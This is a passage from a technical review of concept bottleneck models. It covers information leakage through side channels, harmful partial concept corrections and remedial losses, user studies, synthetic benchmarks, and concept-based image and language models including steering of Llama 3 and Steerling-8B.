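Both scores are close to zero for hard CBMs, as they should be. To check the scores on models that do leak, Parisini and colleagues corrected every concept and measured how far the model then fell short of a predictor trained on true concepts. The correlation between this shortfall and leakage about the label ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight datasets. For an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82.

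One pair of models shows why accuracy can't replace such scores. Both were 100% accurate on the concepts and the label, and they differed only in how much weight training gave to the concepts. After all the concepts were corrected, the model with the larger weight matched the reference predictor, while the other fell 67 percentage points short. Since neither model had made any mistakes, the shortfall came only from replacing concept predictions such as 0.9 with 1.

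Parisini and colleagues then varied one design choice at a time to find what causes leakage. Models with incomplete concepts leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear task predictor for a nonlinear task increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons. Debot and Marra similarly found that a predictor too simple for its task relies on its side channel. Logits leaked more than probabilities. Giving the concepts more weight in training reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and too much weight harmed task performance.

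In CEMs, by contrast, the concept vectors revealed more about other concepts as the weight on the concepts rose. On CUB and one synthetic dataset, Parisini and colleagues also found that, of a concept's two vectors, the one matching its true value predicted the label better, which they call alignment leakage. A correction to "black wings" may therefore help partly because it switches to a vector that better predicts the species, regardless of what black wings imply about the species. So although a bad response to corrections shows that a model leaks, a model that responds well may leak too.

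### Corrections on unfamiliar images

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested corrections on photographs with added noise. As they corrected more concepts, an ordinary CBM's accuracy on noisy photographs approached its accuracy on clean ones, because once the user has set every concept to 0 or 1, the task predictor's input contains none of the noise. A CEM stayed well below its accuracy on clean photographs even with every concept correct, because a correction only chooses between two vectors that the network has computed from the noisy photograph. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

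They propose a minimum standard: after a correction, a model should be at least as accurate as the best possible prediction from the corrected concepts alone, whatever the images look like. Their own design, MixCEM, gives each concept two fixed vectors, which are the same for every photograph, and adds a part $r(x)$ computed from the photograph:

$$z_j^{\text{present}} = \bar{z}_j^{\text{present}} + (1 - H(p_j))\, r_j^{\text{present}}(x),$$

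and likewise for "absent". Here $H(p_j)$ is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits. At a probability of 0.5 it equals 1, so the photograph's part vanishes and only the fixed vector remains. At 0.97 it is about 0.19, so 81% of the photograph's part stays.

MixCEM was more accurate than strong competitors on both familiar and unfamiliar images, with and without corrections. The safeguard depends on the encoder becoming less certain when an image is unusual, as it did with the noisy birds. An encoder that is confidently wrong would let the harmful part through.

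### The case for some leakage

In June 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga argued that the field had been wrong to treat leakage as purely harmful. When the concepts are incomplete, a model must either let some extra information through or be less accurate, and Espinosa Zarlenga considers a model with low accuracy impractical. It is therefore useful to work out which leakage is harmless.

Benign leakage has two conditions. Suppose a model's representation of concept $i$ splits into a part $\bar{C}_i$ that a correction changes and a residual $R_i$ that it leaves alone, and let $R$ be all the residuals together. Sufficiency requires

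$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C),$$

so the residuals must supply everything about the label that the photograph contains and the concepts lack. Localisation requires

$$I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

where $-i$ means all the concepts except $i$. In words, the part that a user corrects must add as much about the label as the true concept would. If the residual already gave away the wing colour, correcting "black wings" would add nothing and this condition would fail.

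To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a full-correction loss, which is the ordinary loss on the label after replacing every concept with its true value:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big].$$

This loss favours sufficiency. With a flexible enough task predictor, the lowest value it can reach is the uncertainty that remains once the concepts and residuals are known,

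$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C).$$

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training can lower the loss only by raising the second term, the information the residuals add. RandInt, which makes random corrections during CEM training, approximates the same loss.

No such proof exists for localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga attributes it to networks' tendency to learn simple solutions, since reading a concept from the neuron that already holds its true value is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. In an experiment that supports this, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network without any loss on its concept predictions, but overwrote 22 of its neurons with true concept values when computing the full-correction loss. The neurons still learned to predict their concepts, with an average ROC area of 80.8, where guessing gives 50.

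The main comparison used two models on CUB with 22 concepts. One was a hybrid CBM with 500 unnamed neurons, trained with the full-correction loss. The other was an independent CBM, which leaks very little. Both had linear task predictors, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare the five largest weights for each species.

| Measure | Hybrid CBM with the loss | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
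| Concept ROC area | 93.65 | 93.90 |
| Top-five weights shared with an independent CBM | 4.31 | 4.45 (a second training run) |

The hybrid was 26 points more accurate, its concept scores were nearly as good, and its most important concepts were almost the same. Without the full-correction loss, the overlap in most important concepts was only 2.01. The hybrid also gained more from corrections. Similar training made other leaky models respond to corrections on several datasets. But on SUN, a scene dataset with only about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga used heavy dropout on the side channel to stop it memorising examples.

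These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins corrections, but they are less persuasive evidence of interpretability. Five named weights of 2 add up to 10, while 500 unnamed weights of 0.1 add up to 50, so the unnamed neurons can dominate a prediction without appearing in the top five. The gain in accuracy shows that these neurons matter. If the hybrid with its side channel switched off did no better than the independent CBM, its Sidechannel Independence Score would be at most 74%.

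Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with incomplete concepts, even a model without leakage can only partly explain its predictions. This confuses explaining a prediction with identifying the bird correctly. When hard concepts are the only input, they fully explain the model's prediction, even if they aren't enough to identify the bird. An auditor may therefore still prefer the less accurate model.

The June paper also sets aside safety concerns, including those about unfamiliar images, as general problems of neural networks. That reasoning is hard to accept for leakage poisoning, because the ordinary CBM recovered from the same noise once users corrected its concepts.

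### When a partial correction does harm

A user who faces 112 concepts will correct only a handful, but the full-correction loss covers only the case in which all of them are right. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) studies what happens when only some concepts are corrected.

Suppose a crow's score exceeds a gull's by

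$$0.5 - 2 \times \text{black wings} + 3 \times \text{black back},$$

where the 0.5 comes from a side channel. The encoder misses both concepts in a photograph of a crow, so the crow leads by 0.5. When a user corrects the wings, the lead becomes −1.5 and the model predicts "gull". When the user also corrects the back, the crow leads by 1.5, more than at the start. If the two concepts always agree in the training data, only the sum of their weights affects the loss, so training has no reason to avoid this odd pair.

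Verghese and colleagues define intervention harm as the average loss after correcting a set of concepts minus the average loss before any correction. A positive value means the corrections made predictions worse. They prove that harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

Their proof uses one concept $C$ and one missing factor $U$, both equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label is a number, $Y = C + bU$, with $b$ greater than 1. The encoder gets the concept wrong with probability $p$, and the side channel stores $Z = \hat{C} \oplus U$, which is 1 when the predicted concept and the missing factor differ. The task predictor recovers the missing factor by comparing the two:

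$$f(c, z) = c + b\,(c \oplus z).$$

If $b = 10$ and both $C$ and $U$ are 1, the label is 11. Suppose the encoder wrongly predicts 0 for $C$ and the side channel stores 1. The model then outputs 0 + 10 = 10, which is off by 1. When a user corrects the concept to 1, the side channel still holds 1, so the comparison gives 0 and the model outputs 1, which is off by 10. The error grows because the side channel encoded the missing factor $U$ relative to the encoder's wrong prediction, so correcting that prediction makes the model decode $U$ incorrectly.

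The average squared error rises from $p$ to $b^2 p$. With an error rate of $p = 1\%$ and $b = 10$, it goes from 0.01 to 1. Increasing $b$ can make the harm arbitrarily large, while decreasing $p$ brings sufficiency closer to exact, though it is never exact in this construction. At an error rate of 1%, the side channel falls about 0.08 bits short of the one bit it should supply. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a model that meets both conditions perfectly. The correction also leaves the share of wrong answers at 1% and only increases the size of their errors.

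Verghese and colleagues present this as a limit on the June paper's argument, but that paper claimed only that benign leakage is necessary for a model to be accurate and correctable, not that it is sufficient. It also said that no property of the representations alone could guarantee useful corrections, because the task predictor matters too. The theorem provides a precise example of this. It doesn't show that the full-correction loss fails, because the proof doesn't involve a predictor trained with that loss.

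### Penalising each harmful step

The experiments do test that loss, along with a remedy. The monotonic loss picks a random set $S$ of corrected concepts and one more concept $i$, and penalises any increase in the loss on the label:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big].$$

If the fourth correction raises the loss from 0.9 to 1.1, the penalty is 0.2. If the loss falls or stays the same, there is no penalty. Training on the monotonic loss can adjust the task predictor and the side channel but not the concept predictions, so it can't reduce the penalty by distorting the concepts.

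On CUB, Verghese and colleagues trained hybrid CBMs with 32 unnamed neurons on 80 sets of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without either extra loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198. With the full-correction loss, it lowered the average loss by 0.0019, but most orders still passed through a harmful state.

| Training | Orders with a harmful state | Largest harm partway | Species accuracy | Concept error (mean squared) |
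|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-correction loss | 91.2% | 0.0054 | 78.21% | 0.1558 |
| Full-correction and monotonic losses | 51.4% | 0.0004 | 78.11% | 0.1461 |

The monotonic loss lowered accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, but accuracy was still above the 77.94% of models trained with neither loss. Concept predictions were slightly worse than in those models, whose concept error was 0.1410.

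Harmful states were very common in these models, but their average effect was tiny. The 91.2% counts any increase in the average loss above 0.00000001. A harm of 0.0054 corresponds to lowering a typical probability for the right species from 50% to 49.7%, and a harm of 0.0004 corresponds to lowering it to 49.98%.

Corrections did more harm when the concepts explained less of the label, both on CUB and in synthetic data. In the synthetic experiments, the full-correction loss mainly reduced the harm after all the corrections, and the monotonic loss mainly reduced the worst harm during the sequence of corrections, so neither could replace the other.

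### What intervenability should measure

The usual curve of accuracy against corrections is an average over many examples and often over random orders. Verghese and colleagues show that looking only at the curve's endpoint can miss harm done along the way. Averaging over orders can also conceal harm, because a dip in one order may be cancelled by a gain in another. A fair test would also report the worst dip and how often dips occur, ideally for the orders users would choose. Random orders include combinations that no real bird has, which may exaggerate the problem.

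A low rate of harm means little unless corrections also bring a worthwhile gain. A model that ignores its concepts never gets worse when someone corrects them, so it has no intervention harm and a monotonic loss of zero. The CUB models with the full-correction loss come close to this. Correcting all 50 of their concepts reduced the average loss by only 0.0019, which would raise a typical probability from 50% to about 50.1%. This experiment used CUB's noisy labels for individual photographs, so corrections could help less than with the cleaned labels that Espinosa Zarlenga used.

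Verghese and colleagues average harm over the whole test set, but a user corrects one photograph at a time. A correction that helps slightly on average can still make a correct prediction wrong for a particular bird, as it did for the raven with black wings.

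## Tests with users, synthetic data and larger models

Most experiments on corrections simulate a user by copying concept labels from the dataset, so the simulated user notices every wrong concept and never makes a mistake. Newer studies use real people, synthetic data or much larger models, and their results show how much the four criteria matter outside the usual benchmarks.

### People judging emails and sparrows

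In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested a CBM with 705 people recruited online. In one study, 363 of them judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person made ten decisions with one of four randomly assigned kinds of help.

The CBM had a linear task predictor and only six concepts per task, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for sparrows. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on eight of the ten, and anyone who always followed it would score 80%.

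| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that the user can change | 83% | 83% |

All three kinds of help were better than no help with emails, but only the two that included concepts were better with sparrows. The overall difference between seeing concepts and seeing only the label was not statistically significant in either study. Concepts may help people notice the model's mistakes. On emails that the model misclassified, people who saw fixed concepts were 68% accurate and those who saw only the label were 55% accurate, though this difference was barely significant.

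Real users corrected far fewer concepts than simulated users do. They changed 22% of the wrong concepts for emails and 33% for sparrows, but also 9% and 5% of the right ones. Users may have made some of those changes to see how the prediction would respond. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did.

With sparrows, people were 88% accurate when they changed at least one concept and 79% accurate when they changed none. There was no such gain with emails. When Bogani and colleagues excluded everyone who never changed a concept, the interactive group's accuracy on sparrows was 86%, and its lead over the label-only group was barely statistically significant. Their claim that interaction helps people more than an unexplained prediction depends on this comparison, which is weak evidence because the exclusion undoes the random assignment. People who try out the concepts may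 be more careful. The researchers reply that the same exclusion made no difference with emails, but being careful may help more on an unfamiliar task.

The study tests whether concept interventions are useful, and it is much larger than two earlier ones, which had 13 to 15 people per condition. It provides little evidence about readable task predictors, because participants saw the concepts but not their weights, and a CEM could have produced the same screen. The study did not test universality, expressive interventions or model interventions.

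### Deciding when to ask a person

Corrections improve the concepts only if the person is more reliable than the encoder. Koh and colleagues' bird encoders got about 3.4% of concepts wrong, so a user who replaced every concept value and was right 95% of the time would raise the error rate to 5%.

Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore train a model to choose, for each concept and for the label, between predicting it and deferring to a person. A wrong prediction costs 1. Deferring costs $\lambda$, plus 1 if the person is wrong. The model should therefore defer when

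$$P(\text{model wrong}) > \lambda + P(\text{person wrong}).$$

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about "black wings" and the person has a 20% chance. With $\lambda = 0.05$, deferring to the person has an expected loss of 0.25, which is lower than the model's 0.30, so the model should defer. The expected loss of deferring rises to 0.35 if $\lambda = 0.15$, and the model should then make its own prediction.

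On CUB, Pugnana and colleagues simulated fallible people using the original annotators' certainty ratings. Concept accuracy levelled off at about 94.9%, and deferring concepts as well as the species was no better than deferring the species alone. Deferral helped much more on a version of CIFAR-10 whose 16 concepts can't distinguish deer from cats. Accuracy was 98.4% when deferring carried no penalty and 82.9% when $\lambda$ was 0.5. Even with no penalty, the model labelled about 82% of the images itself. A person's judgement of the label can therefore supply information that the concepts lack, without a side channel.

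For one sparrow photograph, the model deferred only five of the 112 concepts, including features of the underparts, which grass partly hid. This could suit the many users who never correct anything unprompted. But the answers came from simulations and existing annotations, not from people using the model. The method also treats the concepts as independent, so it doesn't test expressive interventions.

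### Robots with a known labelling rule

With real photographs, it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from the architecture or from the concept labels. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, avoid this problem by generating drawings of two types of robot, Glorps and Drents. Each body part adds to or subtracts from a score:

$$s = 6\,(\text{closed mouth} + \text{round body} + \text{round head} + \text{antennae} + \text{triangular ears}) + 8\,\text{pointy feet} - 3\,\text{knees} - 2\,\text{elbows} - 16.5.$$

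A robot with score $s$ is a Glorp with probability $\sigma(4.2s)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A robot with a closed mouth, round body and round head but none of the other features has a score of 1.5 and is almost certainly a Glorp. If it also has knees, its score is −1.5 and it is almost certainly a Drent. The images are so small that the concept detectors can only guess whether a robot has knees.

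Researchers can change the rule, the frequency of each body part, the image resolution and the quality of the concept labels. They can also describe the robots in text or tables instead of pictures.

Simulated users may correct at most one concept, at most three, or all of them. The procedure picks the concepts most likely to change the robot's predicted type, and picks none if that chance is 20% or less. For example, suppose a robot predicted to be a Drent would be a Glorp if it had pointy feet. The user checks the feet if the detector gives pointy feet a probability of 0.3, but not if it gives 0.1.

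Skirzyński and colleagues tested the CBM, the CEM, ProbCBM and ECBM. ProbCBM represents each concept as a normally distributed vector, and ECBM trains concept detection and label prediction together. An ordinary network reached 88%. The last column uses a concept set that lacks some foot shapes.

| Model | Before corrections | One perfect correction | All, perfect | One, by an 80% accurate expert | All, by the same expert | All, perfect, incomplete concepts |
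|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% | 88.6% | 86.0% | 85.7% |
| CEM | 84.2% | 87.8% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| ProbCBM | 86.8% | 87.2% | 90.2% | 85.4% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| ECBM | 87.3% | 85.0% | 91.0% | 84.4% | 85.4% | 84.3% |

The CBM ranks first when the concepts are right, but the CEM ranks first when foot shapes are missing. Skirzyński and colleagues intend the benchmark for diagnosis rather than ranking, and this change in order supports that use.

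In the incomplete set, 40% of the test robots had foot types absent from training. The CEM's vectors contained the shape of these feet. A simple probe trained on the new types predicted the shape with 99% accuracy, but probes trained on familiar types reached only 30% to 90%. A universal classifier can therefore fail to use information that its vectors contain.

The expert's mistakes matter more as the number of corrections grows. The CBM gained four points from one correction by the 80% accurate expert, but only 1.5 points from correcting everything. Presumably the first correction often fixed the knees, and later ones overwrote concepts that the detector had already predicted correctly.

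How much corrections help also depends on which concepts are corrected wrongly. A language model that corrected the concepts was right about 80% of the time overall but did no better than guessing on those about knees. Its corrections gave the CBM 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with 42% for the simulated expert's. Swapping only their answers about knees reversed the result.

When CLIP had supplied the concept labels for training, perfect corrections lowered the CBM's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, while the CEM's stayed at 84.8%. Rounding the models' own concept scores to 0 or 1 caused a similar loss, which suggests that the cause was leakage, not wrong corrections. In a single run on 25 CUB species, correcting every concept also lowered the accuracy of a CBM with automatic labels, from 84.8% to 44.5%, but raised that of a CBM with human labels from 39.6% to 70.6%.

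Skirzyński and colleagues tested a model intervention by barring the weight on knees from being negative, as a practitioner might after seeing knees on both types of robot. The constraint set the weight to zero and raised the CBM's accuracy before corrections. But correcting every concept then added only one or two points, compared with about eight without the constraint. An edit can therefore look like an improvement while removing most of the benefit of corrections. Their comparison included no rule-based, stochastic or graph model, and they didn't measure whether correcting one concept improved others.

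### Checking Sudoku boards

A second benchmark measures how much work a model saves in checking whether completed Sudoku boards are valid. Each of the 27 concepts is whether a particular row, column or block contains every digit once, and the board is valid only if all 27 are true. The model abstains when its confidence is low, with a target of 99% accuracy on the boards it classifies. The work saved is the share of boards it classifies minus the average share of concepts a person has to check. If it classifies 90% of the boards and a person checks an average of 2.7 of the 27 concepts per board, it saves 90% − 10% = 80%.

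On clear images, the CBM saved 79.8% without any help, while an ordinary network saved 2.6%. But the CBM had a considerable advantage because its encoder combined the digits by row, column and block, and because the model learned from 27 concept labels per board. The ordinary network had to discover the rules from 600 boards. Checking every concept on the deferred boards raised the CEM's figure from 72.5% to 86.1% but lowered the CBM's to 74.5%. Those figures have standard errors of about 6 to 12 points, so they don't establish which architecture is better.

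On blurrier images, the CBM's concept accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 92.3%, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%, because small error rates on single concepts add up across a board. The share of work the model saved without help fell to 58.8%. Long logic rules failed on CUB for the same reason, since each rule combines many concepts.

### Thousands of concepts on ImageNet

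*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs with 4,751 concepts from a language model. The model adds two concept layers to CLIP, one for images and one for text. For each class, it multiplies the image's score on each concept by the class name's score on the same concept, then adds up the five largest products. It predicts the class with the highest total.

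This model reached 81.9% accuracy on ImageNet and 75.0% on CUB, compared with 83.9% and 84.5% for a linear classifier on CLIP's own representation. Its ImageNet accuracy fell to 69.3% with only 500 concepts. The model has no side channel and is not a universal classifier.

Shi and colleagues simulated corrections by using an object detector to mark which concepts were present in an image, then trying several ways of changing the image's scores. In the table, $\delta$ is the 90th percentile of the positive scores, a high but normal value.

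| Change | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet errors fixed | Correct ImageNet predictions spoiled | CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | – | – | 76.5% |
| Add $0.5\delta$ to each marked concept | 87.1% | 41.1% | 2.7% | 83.2% |
| Add $\delta$ | 84.7% | 51.1% | 7.8% | 77.2% |
| Add $2\delta$ | 77.3% | 52.8% | 17.3% | 71.7% |
| Set unmarked concepts to 0 | 50.7% | 27.0% | 44.0% | 52.5% |
| Replace all scores with 1 or 0 | 49.4% | 45.7% | 49.8% | 58.6% |

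Small additions worked best because they add evidence without erasing the information in the model's original scores. Suppose an image of a raven scores 2 for "black wings" and 3 for "thick beak", but the detector marks only the wings. The class name "crow" scores 1 and 0 on these concepts, and "raven" scores 0.7 on both. With the original image scores, "raven" leads "crow" by 3.5 to 2. Adding 3.3 to the wings score, about $0.5\delta$ on ImageNet, keeps "raven" ahead by 5.8 to 5.3. Adding 6.6 instead puts "crow" ahead by 8.6 to 8.1. Replacing every image score with 1 or 0 is even worse, because it discards the strength of each score and treats everything the detector missed as absent.

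The gain probably overstates what a user could achieve. Shi and colleagues produced the concept labels with a detector that searched only for concepts listed for the image's true class, so the labels partly reveal that class. In another test, removing every concept outside that list raised ImageNet accuracy to 86.5%, nearly as high as the best correction did. Adding the same amounts to shuffled concepts gave only 81.1%, but shuffling also scrambles the information about the true class.

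Shi and colleagues tested model interventions on only a few examples. In one, they gave "barbershop" and "barber chair" the same score for the concept "a customer", which corrected five predictions in a sample of 100 and made two others wrong. They didn't test expressive interventions.

### Language models with named concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built text classifiers with 208 to 476 concepts on RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters. Accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary RoBERTa classifier on all four datasets, and higher on two. Part of this accuracy came from setting a concept's training score to zero when ChatGPT had listed the concept for a class other than the text's own. A negative review that praises the food therefore gets a zero for "great food". This step raised accuracy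 by about 3.6 points on average, but it also trains the concept scores to reflect the label.

These classifiers support model interventions. When Sun and colleagues deleted the concept "overpriced", the predicted sentiment of 2,726 restaurant and shop reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of these reviews as complaining about prices, which is good evidence that the edit affected the intended reviews.

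Generating text is harder, because no short list of concepts determines the next word. Sun and colleagues adapted the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to use 2 to 14 concepts and a side channel of unnamed neurons. They trained a classifier to predict the concepts from the side channel, and trained the side channel to make those predictions fail. To steer the model towards sports news, for example, a user sets the "sport" neuron to 100 and the others to 0. The text then matched the chosen concept 76% to 95% of the time, compared with 21% to 69% without this adversarial training.

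Steering may lower the quality of the text. On Yelp reviews, the text's perplexity was 13.0, compared with 6.6 for an ordinary Llama 3. Perplexity is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability. Sun and colleagues consider such differences too small to matter. *Concept Layers* (2025) raises another objection, that these models remain tied to one task.

Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs released in February 2026, has the same number of parameters but is a general-purpose model. Guide Labs trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens, and the company's *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports performance within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* found that capability and interpretability both improved as the company increased computing power across three orders of magnitude. This is encouraging for larger models,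 although the company's "concept contribution" measure counts unnamed concepts.

Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* demonstrates three interventions on Steerling-8B, which are adding a concept, suppressing one and combining several. Unlike the corrections in image experiments, steering has no true concept value to restore, because the user chooses what the text should be about. Successful steering shows that a concept can control the output, but not that the model used that concept to produce the text it generated without steering.
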